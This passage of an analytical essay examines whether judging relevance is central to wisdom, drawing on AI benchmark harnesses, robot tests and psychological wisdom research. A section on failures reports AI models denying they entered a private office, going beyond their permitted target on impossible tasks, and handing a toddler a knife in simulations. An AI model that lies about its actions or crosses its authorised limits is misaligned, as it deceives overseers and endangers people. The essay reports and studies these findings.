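The scores in the top two rows come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup. So it matters what that setup does, especially whether it directs the model's attention.

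The setups differ in their "harness", the software that shows the model each new screen and passes its moves to the game. In July, OpenAI noticed that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking that led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

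ARC Prize now reports results for both setups. In the standard setup, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Neither setup includes hints about the games, so GPT-6.2 Astra's extra 30 points in the adapted setup don't come from people telling it what is relevant. The model still has to work that out itself, using the memory that people supplied.

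The standard setup is arguably a harder test of relevance, because a model that can keep only its notes has to decide what to write down before it knows what the next level will require. Granny's host was in the same position when she complained about the veal, long before anyone was planning a dinner. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this reading. At its "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one, so it could evidently work out the games but lost much of what it had learned when using the standard harness. However, the human players kept their memories between moves, so the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people.

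The gap also appears outside OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore didn't solve the games by trying everything, which a model with a good memory could have done but which would have shown little about relevance. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

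In its notes for one turn of one game, the model recorded the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and that the player was facing west. These are fluents in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, and no programmer had chosen them. In another game, a maze with guards and patrols, ARC Prize let the model write and run code. It wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Dennett hoped, modestly, that a snack-making robot would be surprised by concrete mayonnaise, and a program that compares predictions with observations makes that kind of surprise possible.

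This challenges the claim by Jaeger and colleagues that a learning program always works within a frame that someone supplied. People gave GPT-6 Astra a screen and a set of moves, but it worked out for itself the rules, the goal and which facts were worth recording. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the games are still small worlds, even if their contents are hidden at first. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The player also knows that there is something to win, and can see from the level number when a guess about the goal was right. A dinner guest's expression is a much less reliable signal than the level number, and it comes too late to act on.

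Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, argues something similar in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that GPT-6 Astra builds such models, but thinks the key question is how robustly it does so, and expects trouble in open-ended tasks. The games also draw on basic knowledge that people bring to any new setting. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people talked through their reasoning as they played, recommends new tests that challenge such expectations. If a game's designer and player share expectations about what a game is likely to involve, the player's first guesses about what matters will tend to be good.

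### Robots and cars

A robot's surroundings contain far more detail than a game screen, and little of it is there for a reason. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

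This design also makes the model choose what to remember. A note that the shelf is two metres to the left of the door won't help in the next room, but a note about how far the robot can lean before it falls will. The 39 failures are not necessarily all failures to judge relevance, because a robot can drop the box even when the model has correctly judged what matters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the best models can now do most of the basic tasks it has set for robot arms in a laboratory.

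Some errors do look like failures of relevance. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a simulated robot that had to lift a pot with both hands. The model controlling it recognized the pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after somebody told it to hold the handles. The model had very probably learned what handles are for, just as the models in the car wash test had learned what a car wash does, but it didn't use that knowledge until someone mentioned the handles.

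Memory mattered here too. The system put a block into a box in all four arrangements tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it, rather like the *Sphex* wasp at its burrow.

Driverless cars have much more real-world experience. Waymo's cars run on software the company built for driving rather than on language models, so their record is evidence about machines that act in general, not about the models in the rest of this section. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It also reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

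The two facts are compatible because most miles are ordinary, and on those a car that never gets tired or distracted has a great advantage over people. Physically, a line of patrol cars across a freeway is some slow vehicles with a gap beside them. A car could measure their positions perfectly and still miss that the police want everyone to stay behind them. The car's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it missed this or recognized the police and responded badly.

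### Failing to notice, or noticing and going ahead

R1 left with the bomb because it never worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. A robot that worked this out and pulled the wagon anyway would also have been blown up, but its designers would have had a different fault to fix. More knowledge about wagons might help R1, but it wouldn't help the second robot.

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, once as written descriptions and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios but were much less safe when controlling the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues attributed this to the models often failing to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

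We would expect this contrast with the written version if the difficulty were noticing what matters. A written description has to mention the toddler and the knife, so it singles them out in a way that a camera image doesn't. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept the situation the same and changed only how it was presented to the model, whereas Kilov and colleagues compared different cases. But errors in recognizing objects could explain part of the result, since a model can mistake a knife for a spoon without misjudging what is relevant.

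In another scenario, the robot entered a private office. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 then denied having gone in, although it knew or suspected that it had. This was a failure of honesty, because the model had noticed at least by the time it answered. We can't tell from the denial whether it recognized the office as private before going in. Both scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so neither figure estimates how often they would happen in somebody's home.

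Software agents can do harm by deleting files, sending messages or entering systems that nobody meant them to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test prompted by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives an agent a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

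An agent that crosses a boundary of this kind has probably treated the limit as one consideration among several, as the models in the car wash test treated the need for the car. Unlike the host, who failed to think of the veal, the agent was told its limits in the assignment, and a hard task gives it a motive to stretch them. But an agent can also lose track of a limit during a long task, and the 48% doesn't distinguish between these two causes. The 0% also doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra foresees side effects in general, because respecting a stated boundary is easier than recognizing where one is needed.

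What an agent wrote before acting is better evidence of whether it overlooked a side effect or misjudged it than what it says afterwards. Asking about the damage points it out, so an agent that explains it well may not have noticed it before. If its earlier reasoning mentions that a command will also delete a colleague's files, and it runs the command anyway, then it noticed the side effect and misjudged it. If the reasoning never mentions the files, the agent may have overlooked them, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced it.

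Researchers could learn more by using pairs of tasks, like those Li and colleagues used for everyday decisions. In one version, the folder an agent has to clear would contain the only copy of someone's work, and in the other, a spare copy. The instructions would not mention whether another copy existed, but the agent could find out by looking. An agent that never looked would clear the folder in both versions. One that looked and left the folder alone only when it held the sole copy would have done what R1 could not. One that looked and cleared the folder in both versions would have a fault that better noticing would not fix.

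## Whether judging relevance is the missing part of wisdom

Psychologists mostly define wisdom by listing its parts. If judging relevance is the missing part, their lists should not include it.

### What the main accounts list

In the Berlin wisdom model, which Paul Baltes and colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, wisdom is expertise in the difficult matters of life. Researchers measure wisdom by asking people to think aloud about a short problem. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) gives the example of a 15-year-old girl who wants to move out of her family home immediately. Trained raters then score each answer on five criteria.

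The common wisdom model came out of a 2019 meeting in Toronto, where wisdom researchers tried to settle their disagreements. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues (2020), in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, define wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Vervaeke was one of the paper's ten authors. *The Missing Links* (2020), a commentary, sets out the four components of the model's metacognitive side.

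In *Imagining and building wise machines*, psychologists and AI researchers Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) drew up a similar list for machines. They argue that AI systems have become smart without becoming wise, and that metacognition is the main thing missing.

| Account | What it lists | Closest item to judging relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom model | Factual knowledge about life, knowledge of strategies, life-span contextualism, value relativism, managing uncertainty | Life-span contextualism: considering how people's circumstances and stage of life affect their views and behaviour |
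| Common wisdom model | Moral aspirations, balance of viewpoints, epistemic humility, context adaptability, multiple perspectives | Context adaptability |
| Johnson and colleagues | Intellectual humility, deferring to expertise, scenario flexibility, context adaptability, seeking perspectives, balancing viewpoints | Context adaptability: identifying what makes a situation comparable to others or distinct from them |

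All three accounts therefore already include sensitivity to context, though not every account of wisdom does. The Three-Dimensional Model, for example, lists curiosity about life, compassion and reflection. Johnson and colleagues also recognize why sensitivity to context matters. They write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," partly because a textbook supplies the information each problem requires.

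But listing an ability doesn't explain it. Comparing situations, like sorting things into categories, requires knowing which similarities matter, and the definition of context adaptability assumes this knowledge. Life-span contextualism is also narrower than judging relevance, because it is about how circumstances shape people. It would cover the girl's age and her parents' upbringing, but not that the last bus has gone.

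Relevance is missing from many of the tests, however. In the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, Grossmann (2024) objects that researchers rely too much on context-free questionnaires, and so don't assess whether a strategy such as intellectual humility suits a specific situation. Even a questionnaire about a specific event can leave relevance out. In one, people rate how far they "put myself in the other person's shoes" during a recent conflict, but don't report what they noticed when they did. Tests of AI have a similar gap. In the 2026 version of their article, Johnson and colleagues report that existing benchmarks of metacognition have focused on calibration.

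The Berlin test does better here. Its problems are so short that people have to think of most of the considerations themselves, such as why the girl wants to leave and whether she is in danger at home.

### Foolishness as a failure to use what one knows

Vervaeke and Ferraro think that a list of wisdom's features, however complete, is only half of a theory of wisdom, because it describes the result but not the process that leads to it. They take this distinction from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who pointed out that people can either define knowledge and ask what produces it, or describe a way of acquiring it and call the result knowledge. Each approach implicitly relies on the other. According to *Navigating the unknown*, a review of the field, wisdom research has since moved from describing rare examples of wisdom to specifying processes.

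Their own account starts with foolishness, which can't simply be a lack of knowledge or intelligence, because knowledgeable and intelligent people do foolish things. Someone might give excellent advice about marriage and still make a mess of their own. Learning more about marriage wouldn't help this person much, because they already have the facts but don't treat them as important. They need an "appropriate realization of the relevance of the facts already at hand".

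Vervaeke and Ferraro use an idea from the psychologist David Perkins to explain why such mistakes persist. The brain organizes itself through feedback loops, which usually help it adapt, but a loop can also reinforce a bad way of seeing things. Their example is depression. Someone who interprets a friend's silence as rejection might stop calling, hear from the friend even less, and become more convinced of the rejection. New facts make little difference because the person interprets them in the same way.

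They recommend two learned styles of thinking. Active open-mindedness means looking for one's own biases and correcting them with more careful inference. Mindfulness means noticing how one is paying attention, so that one can shift it. A further skill, which they call *sophrosyne*, from the Greek, coordinates the two. A person who has it doesn't need to fight temptation, because harmful things no longer stand out as attractive.

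People can develop this skill by "internalizing the sage", which means they practise seeing a situation as a wiser person would. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite evidence from Baltes and Ursula Staudinger that people did better on wisdom tasks after imagining a conversation with someone else. An imagined sage knows only what the person imagining them knows, but a change of viewpoint could be enough if foolishness is a failure to use facts one already has.

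They argue convincingly for a process, but the one they offer is still rather short on detail. Open-mindedness, mindfulness and *sophrosyne* are also a list, and psychologists already have questionnaires for the first two. Mindfulness, as they describe it, includes attending to how one tells the relevant from the irrelevant. Someone who got better at this would naturally judge relevance better, but this doesn't explain how they would do it. The three trade-offs in Vervaeke's earlier theory were meant to supply a mechanism, but they don't determine which facts a person selects.

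### The adviser and the visa

Suppose Nadia asks a career adviser whether to take a job abroad. She earns €60,000 a year, her husband Omar earns €50,000, and the new job pays €85,000.

The adviser gives well-calibrated forecasts of clients' chances of promotion, admits to knowing little about rents in the new city, and suggests someone who knows more. The adviser also makes a fair case for staying and weighs the higher salary against leaving a team that Nadia likes.

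But the adviser never mentions that Nadia's visa would bar Omar from working. The couple's income would fall from €110,000 to €85,000, so what looks like a gain of €25,000 is a loss of €25,000.

The adviser read the visa rules last month, and Nadia mentioned Omar's job in the first five minutes. The adviser had both facts but never put them together, which is foolishness in Vervaeke and Ferraro's sense rather than ordinary ignorance. They might not agree that it shows a lack of wisdom, since they hold that advising other people takes only a good theory and that real wisdom changes the person who has it. That seems too strict, because this adviser had a good theory of visas and still didn't apply it to Nadia's case.

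There are at least three ways to describe what went wrong.

According to the **trait claim**, judging relevance is another part of wisdom, alongside qualities such as calibration, humility and balance. The adviser had those three but couldn't judge relevance, much as someone can be generous and brave but not patient.

The **prerequisite claim** is that every other quality of wisdom depends on judging relevance. The adviser was humble about rents, but there are countless other things the adviser doesn't know, and humility is useful only about the ones that matter. Fairness also depends on judging relevance. The adviser weighed salary against colleagues very carefully but left out the most important consideration.

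According to the **by-product claim**, people have no separate ability to judge relevance, and they find what is relevant when their other qualities work together. If the adviser had asked to hear Omar's side, the question of whether Omar could work there would probably have come up within minutes.

A defender of the by-product claim could also reasonably object that the example is unfair. The common wisdom model includes considering multiple perspectives, and this adviser considered only Nadia's, so the adviser never had all the qualities on the list. One could reply that the move also affects Nadia's parents, colleagues and landlord, so the adviser would need a sense of relevance to pick out Omar. But a habit of always asking about the spouse would also lead the adviser to Omar. The reply works better in unfamiliar cases, where no habit covers the person who matters.

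Humility and fairness may require the ability to judge relevance, but they also require memory and language, which aren't usually considered the missing part of wisdom. The claim that judging relevance is a prerequisite is therefore interesting only if it means that differences in this ability explain much of the difference between wise people and others.

The three claims lead to different predictions about training. If relevance is a prerequisite, teaching people to find the facts that matter should also make their humility and fairness more useful. If it is a by-product, teaching people humility and perspective-taking should improve their sense of relevance. If it is a separate trait, each kind of training should mostly improve its own target. More than one of these could be true, and Vervaeke and Ferraro expect each improvement to lead to further improvement in the others.

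### Do measures of wisdom share a common factor?

If one ability lay behind all the parts of wisdom, we might expect people who scored well on one wisdom test to score well on the others. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compared the Berlin test with three questionnaires. The Berlin test's correlations with them were 0.23, 0.25 and 0.30, and even the highest of these means that the two tests share only 9% of their variance. Two pairs of questionnaires correlated more strongly, at 0.50 and 0.58, but the third pair's correlation was 0.26.

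Random error in the tests doesn't explain these low figures. The Berlin test and the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.86, and correcting for random error raises the correlation between the two tests only from 0.25 to about 0.29. When Glück and colleagues looked for factors behind the scores, they found three, which largely corresponded to three of the tests. The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.11 to 0.17, and they saw "not much evidence for a strong common factor".

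Glück and Weststrate argue that scores on different wisdom tests correlate weakly because the tests cover different parts of wisdom, like the blind men in the old story who each touch a different part of an elephant. A difficult situation calls for both knowledge and calm, for example, and people who have one may not have the other. Low correlations are therefore compatible with wisdom being one thing made of several necessary parts, but they are harder to reconcile with a single ability that drives all the parts.

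The five criteria of the Berlin test correlate more strongly with one another, from 0.39 to 0.76. Life-span contextualism, the criterion closest to judging relevance, has an average correlation of 0.60 with the other four. Only factual knowledge has a higher average, at 0.62, and the remaining three average between 0.47 and 0.51. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if sensitivity to context were central to wisdom. But raters score all five criteria from the same spoken answer, so a long and fluent answer could raise every score. The raters also agreed less about contextualism than about the other criteria.

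Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, followed 499 North American adults for a year. At intervals, the participants recalled a bad experience and rated how much they had used four features of wisdom: intellectual humility, recognizing uncertainty and change, taking other perspectives and searching for a compromise. A model that treated the features as a network, distinct but linked, fitted the answers better than models that assumed a common trait behind them all. How much people used each feature and how relevant they thought it was both varied between situations. Their wisdom scores were less stable over time than their personality traits.

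This is good evidence against a single, steady trait of wisdom, at least as people report it, but much weaker evidence against the prerequisite claim. Reading is a prerequisite for both history and chemistry exams, but in a class where everyone reads well, it explains little about who gets the best marks. Vervaeke and Ferraro might even welcome the network, since they describe wisdom as a system whose parts strengthen one another. They predict that mindfulness and active open-mindedness will go together in wise people. But we should expect the same correlation if the by-product claim is true.

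Reports of this kind also miss what people overlook, because people can't report a fact that never occurred to them. Nadia's adviser could honestly report having been humble and fair without mentioning the visa. Tests that score performance avoid this problem, and *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) analyses the two kinds of test separately for their links with age, intelligence and personality. But a performance test could distinguish between the three claims only if it counted the decisive facts that people overlook.

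### Calibrated advice that misses the point

Predictions can be well calibrated even if they ignore a relevant fact. Suppose 100 clients have job offers abroad, and the visa would bar the spouses of 20 of them from working. Of these 20 clients, 4 are later glad that they moved, compared with 76 of the other 80. Overall, 80 of the 100 are glad.

One adviser never thinks about visas and tells every client that they have an 80% chance of being glad. Another asks about the spouse, and tells the 20 clients that their chance is 20% and the other 80 that theirs is 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, because the share of clients who end up glad matches the forecast they were given. The Brier score, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "glad" as 1 and "not glad" as 0, so a lower score is better.

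| | Forecast for the 20 | Forecast for the 80 | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the visa | 80% | 80% | Perfect | 0.16 |
| Considers the visa | 20% | 95% | Perfect | 0.07 |

Statisticians call the difference of 0.09 "resolution", which reflects how well forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. The strictest version of the prerequisite claim is therefore false, since the adviser who ignores visas is as well calibrated as anyone could be. A weaker version still holds, because this adviser's calibration does not help the 20 people who most need a warning. Resolution is not a pure measure of relevance, though, since a forecaster may also fail to separate the cases because the decisive fact was impossible to find out.

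Researchers have concentrated on calibration, so it is less certain whether calibration and judging relevance are separate skills in practice. The nearest evidence is the study of moral relevance by Kilov and colleagues, in which language models were about as good as people at giving reasons, but several were worse than people at picking out relevant features buried in a case. This is evidence that judging relevance is separate from deliberation, but not that it is separate from calibration.

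A direct test would be to give models a hundred cases like Nadia's and have them report after each one how confident they were that they had raised everything important. A model that raised the decisive fact in 60% of cases and always reported 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated about its omissions, but it would still fail 40% of the clients.

### Would a relevance score predict good advice?

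If judging relevance adds something to the familiar qualities, scores for those qualities should predict who gives good advice better when combined with a relevance score. None of the four measures that Glück and colleagues compared includes a separate relevance score, but one would not be hard to design. Advisers could read cases that contain a decisive but easily missed fact, and earn points for raising it without a hint. They would lose points for raising irrelevant facts, so that they couldn't score well by listing everything.

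How much such a score could add depends on how far it overlaps with the others. Suppose a combined trait score and a relevance score each have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of advice. The trait score alone then accounts for 25% of the variation in quality. Together, the two account for

0.5 / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.3, the total rises to 38%, which would be a substantial improvement. If r is 0.9, it rises only to 26%, and the by-product claim would look much better.

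The main danger is circularity. If the judges mark down the adviser's work for omitting the visa, and the relevance score also counts the visa, the score will predict quality by definition. Researchers would need to measure relevance on one set of cases and the quality of advice on another, perhaps by how clients fared a few years later. They would also need many clients for each adviser because, as Glück and Weststrate point out, wise behaviour can still end badly when a situation has no good way out. Glück and Weststrate also note that psychologists have struggled to say which existing test is best because they have no independent standard of who is wise.

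Even a large improvement would only support the trait claim over the by-product claim. It wouldn't show that relevance is what unites the other qualities, and there are other candidates.

### Metacognition as the integrator

Johnson and colleagues say that metacognition does this job. They observe that people have plenty of rules of thumb, which often conflict. If Nadia followed "look before you leap," she would wait, but if she followed "he who hesitates is lost," she would accept tomorrow. Through metacognition, people seek out the information such rules need, settle conflicts between them, and check whether the result is plausible.

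Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who recognizes that she doesn't understand her patient's symptoms and consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient limits how far the colleague's knowledge applies, and then accepts the colleague's view. In the published version, they describe this step of considering the patient's situation as assessing relevance. On their account, then, judging relevance is one of metacognition's tasks.

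The best argument for this view is that it offers steps that might have uncovered the visa. In another of their examples, Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what went wrong. Nadia's adviser could have imagined the couple coming home miserable after a year. One likely reason is that Omar had nothing to do all day, and that thought leads easily to the visa. The adviser could do this without already suspecting that visas mattered. Something similar may work for language models. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which asking a model whether it could be wrong led it to consider possible errors and biases.

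However, a move abroad can go wrong in hundreds of ways, and something still has to bring Omar's empty days to mind ahead of the weather or the food. Monitoring one's own thinking may produce a sense that something is missing without showing what it is.

The evidence for a general metacognitive ability is also mostly about confidence, which is very different from noticing which facts matter. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* reports that people's confidence was fairly consistent across domains. But after a set of tests, they adjusted their confidence separately in each domain, based on how they had done there. So an adviser might be good in general at judging when to feel sure, yet still have to learn about gaps in their knowledge of family matters separately from gaps in finance.

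### Practical wisdom as the integrator

The older candidate is *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, call it a "meta-virtue" because it governs the other virtues. It lets a person recognize which virtues a situation calls for and decide what to do when they conflict, for instance when honesty would mean being disloyal to a friend. A report by the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues (2023) describes a four-part model of *phronesis*. One part, moral perception, is closely related to judging relevance.

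Kristjánsson and colleagues accept that the common wisdom model comes close to this idea. They argue that practical wisdom also explains what moves people to act, because it includes moral emotions and a conception of a good life. Critics had complained that the common model neglected emotion and was vague about morality.

This gives practical wisdom an advantage over metacognition. A fact is relevant only if it bears on something at stake, and a conception of a good life determines what is at stake. Nadia's adviser treated the question as one about a career. Someone who cared how both Nadia and Omar would live abroad would have been much less likely to overlook Omar's work.

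A sharp sense of relevance isn't enough for wisdom. A swindler who notices that a widow is lonely and has just inherited a house is good at picking out what matters for his purposes. Aristotle had a separate word for this cleverness, *deinotes*. Vervaeke and Ferraro likewise hold that wisdom can serve only a good life, and they add a theory of flourishing to their account of foolishness. So even on their view, a list of traits such as calibration and humility leaves out more than the ability to judge relevance.

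But caring doesn't guarantee noticing. Granny's host wanted very much to please her and still forgot what she had said about veal. Practical wisdom is defined to include moral perception, so appealing to it doesn't explain how anyone perceives the right things. Kristjánsson and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how it develops or how to cultivate it.

### Doing without an integrator

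Some critics think that nothing needs to play this role. *Phronesis as moral decathlon* replies to the philosopher Miller and the psychologist Lapsley, who argue that simpler and better-researched abilities can do everything practical wisdom is supposed to do. The same argument applies to relevance. Memory supplies Omar's job, knowledge supplies the visa rule, and perspective-taking supplies his point of view, so there may be nothing left for a sense of relevance to do.

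Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson (2023), in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, observe that many ethical systems have a master virtue to settle conflicts, such as justice for Plato or love of one's neighbour in Christianity. But a well-known list of 24 character strengths in positive psychology has no master virtue. It relies on the assumption that developing one strength will improve the others.

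The comparison with a decathlon is meant to defend practical wisdom as a single whole with many parts. But it can also help the critics, because a decathlete's score is the sum of ten results, with no separate score for overall decathlon ability. A defender could answer that the muscle that helps in the shot put is a burden in the 1,500 metres, so a decathlete has to decide how to divide the training. It remains unclear whether that decision takes a special ability or just ordinary planning.

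The adviser in Nadia's case remembered what Omar did for a living and knew what the visa allowed, and could have stated either fact if asked. But the adviser didn't connect the two without being asked. The critics can reply that this is simply how memory works, and that some people's knowledge is better connected than others'. Chow's bookcase suggested the same thing.

If that reply is right and finding what is relevant depends on how well a person's knowledge is organized, this ability should vary a great deal from one subject to another. An immigration lawyer would notice Omar's problem at once but might miss a dangerous combination of medicines, and a pharmacist would do the reverse. Judging relevance would then be part of expertise rather than a general trait. Vervaeke and Ferraro are committed to the opposite view, since they distinguish wisdom from expertise partly by its generality.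 Researchers could test the two views by giving the same people cases from several fields and controlling for what they know about each.

### Is relevance just another name for good judgment?

Explaining the adviser's mistake as a failure to see what was relevant may only restate that the adviser judged badly. It would be like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has sleep-inducing power.

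Whether the objection succeeds depends on how broadly one uses the word "relevance". Another adviser might have mentioned the visa but dismissed it as a detail the couple could sort out later. Both advisers would have judged badly and left Nadia and Omar equally poor, but only one would have left the visa out. Anyone with a transcript of the meeting and the visa rules could have told which one long before the couple moved. If relevance means only bringing up the facts that matter, it is a part of good judgment that researchers can score separately.

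Vervaeke and Ferraro define realizing relevance more broadly, to include attention, motivation and how much a person cares about a piece of information, so the adviser who dismissed the visa failed at it too. This makes it far more plausible that relevance unites the parts of wisdom, but mainly because the definition covers most of them. It also makes the idea harder to test, since almost any bad decision would count as a failure of relevance. If relevance is defined narrowly, the objection fails, but relevance doesn't account for all of good judgment, because an adviser can find the decisive fact and still give it too little weight.
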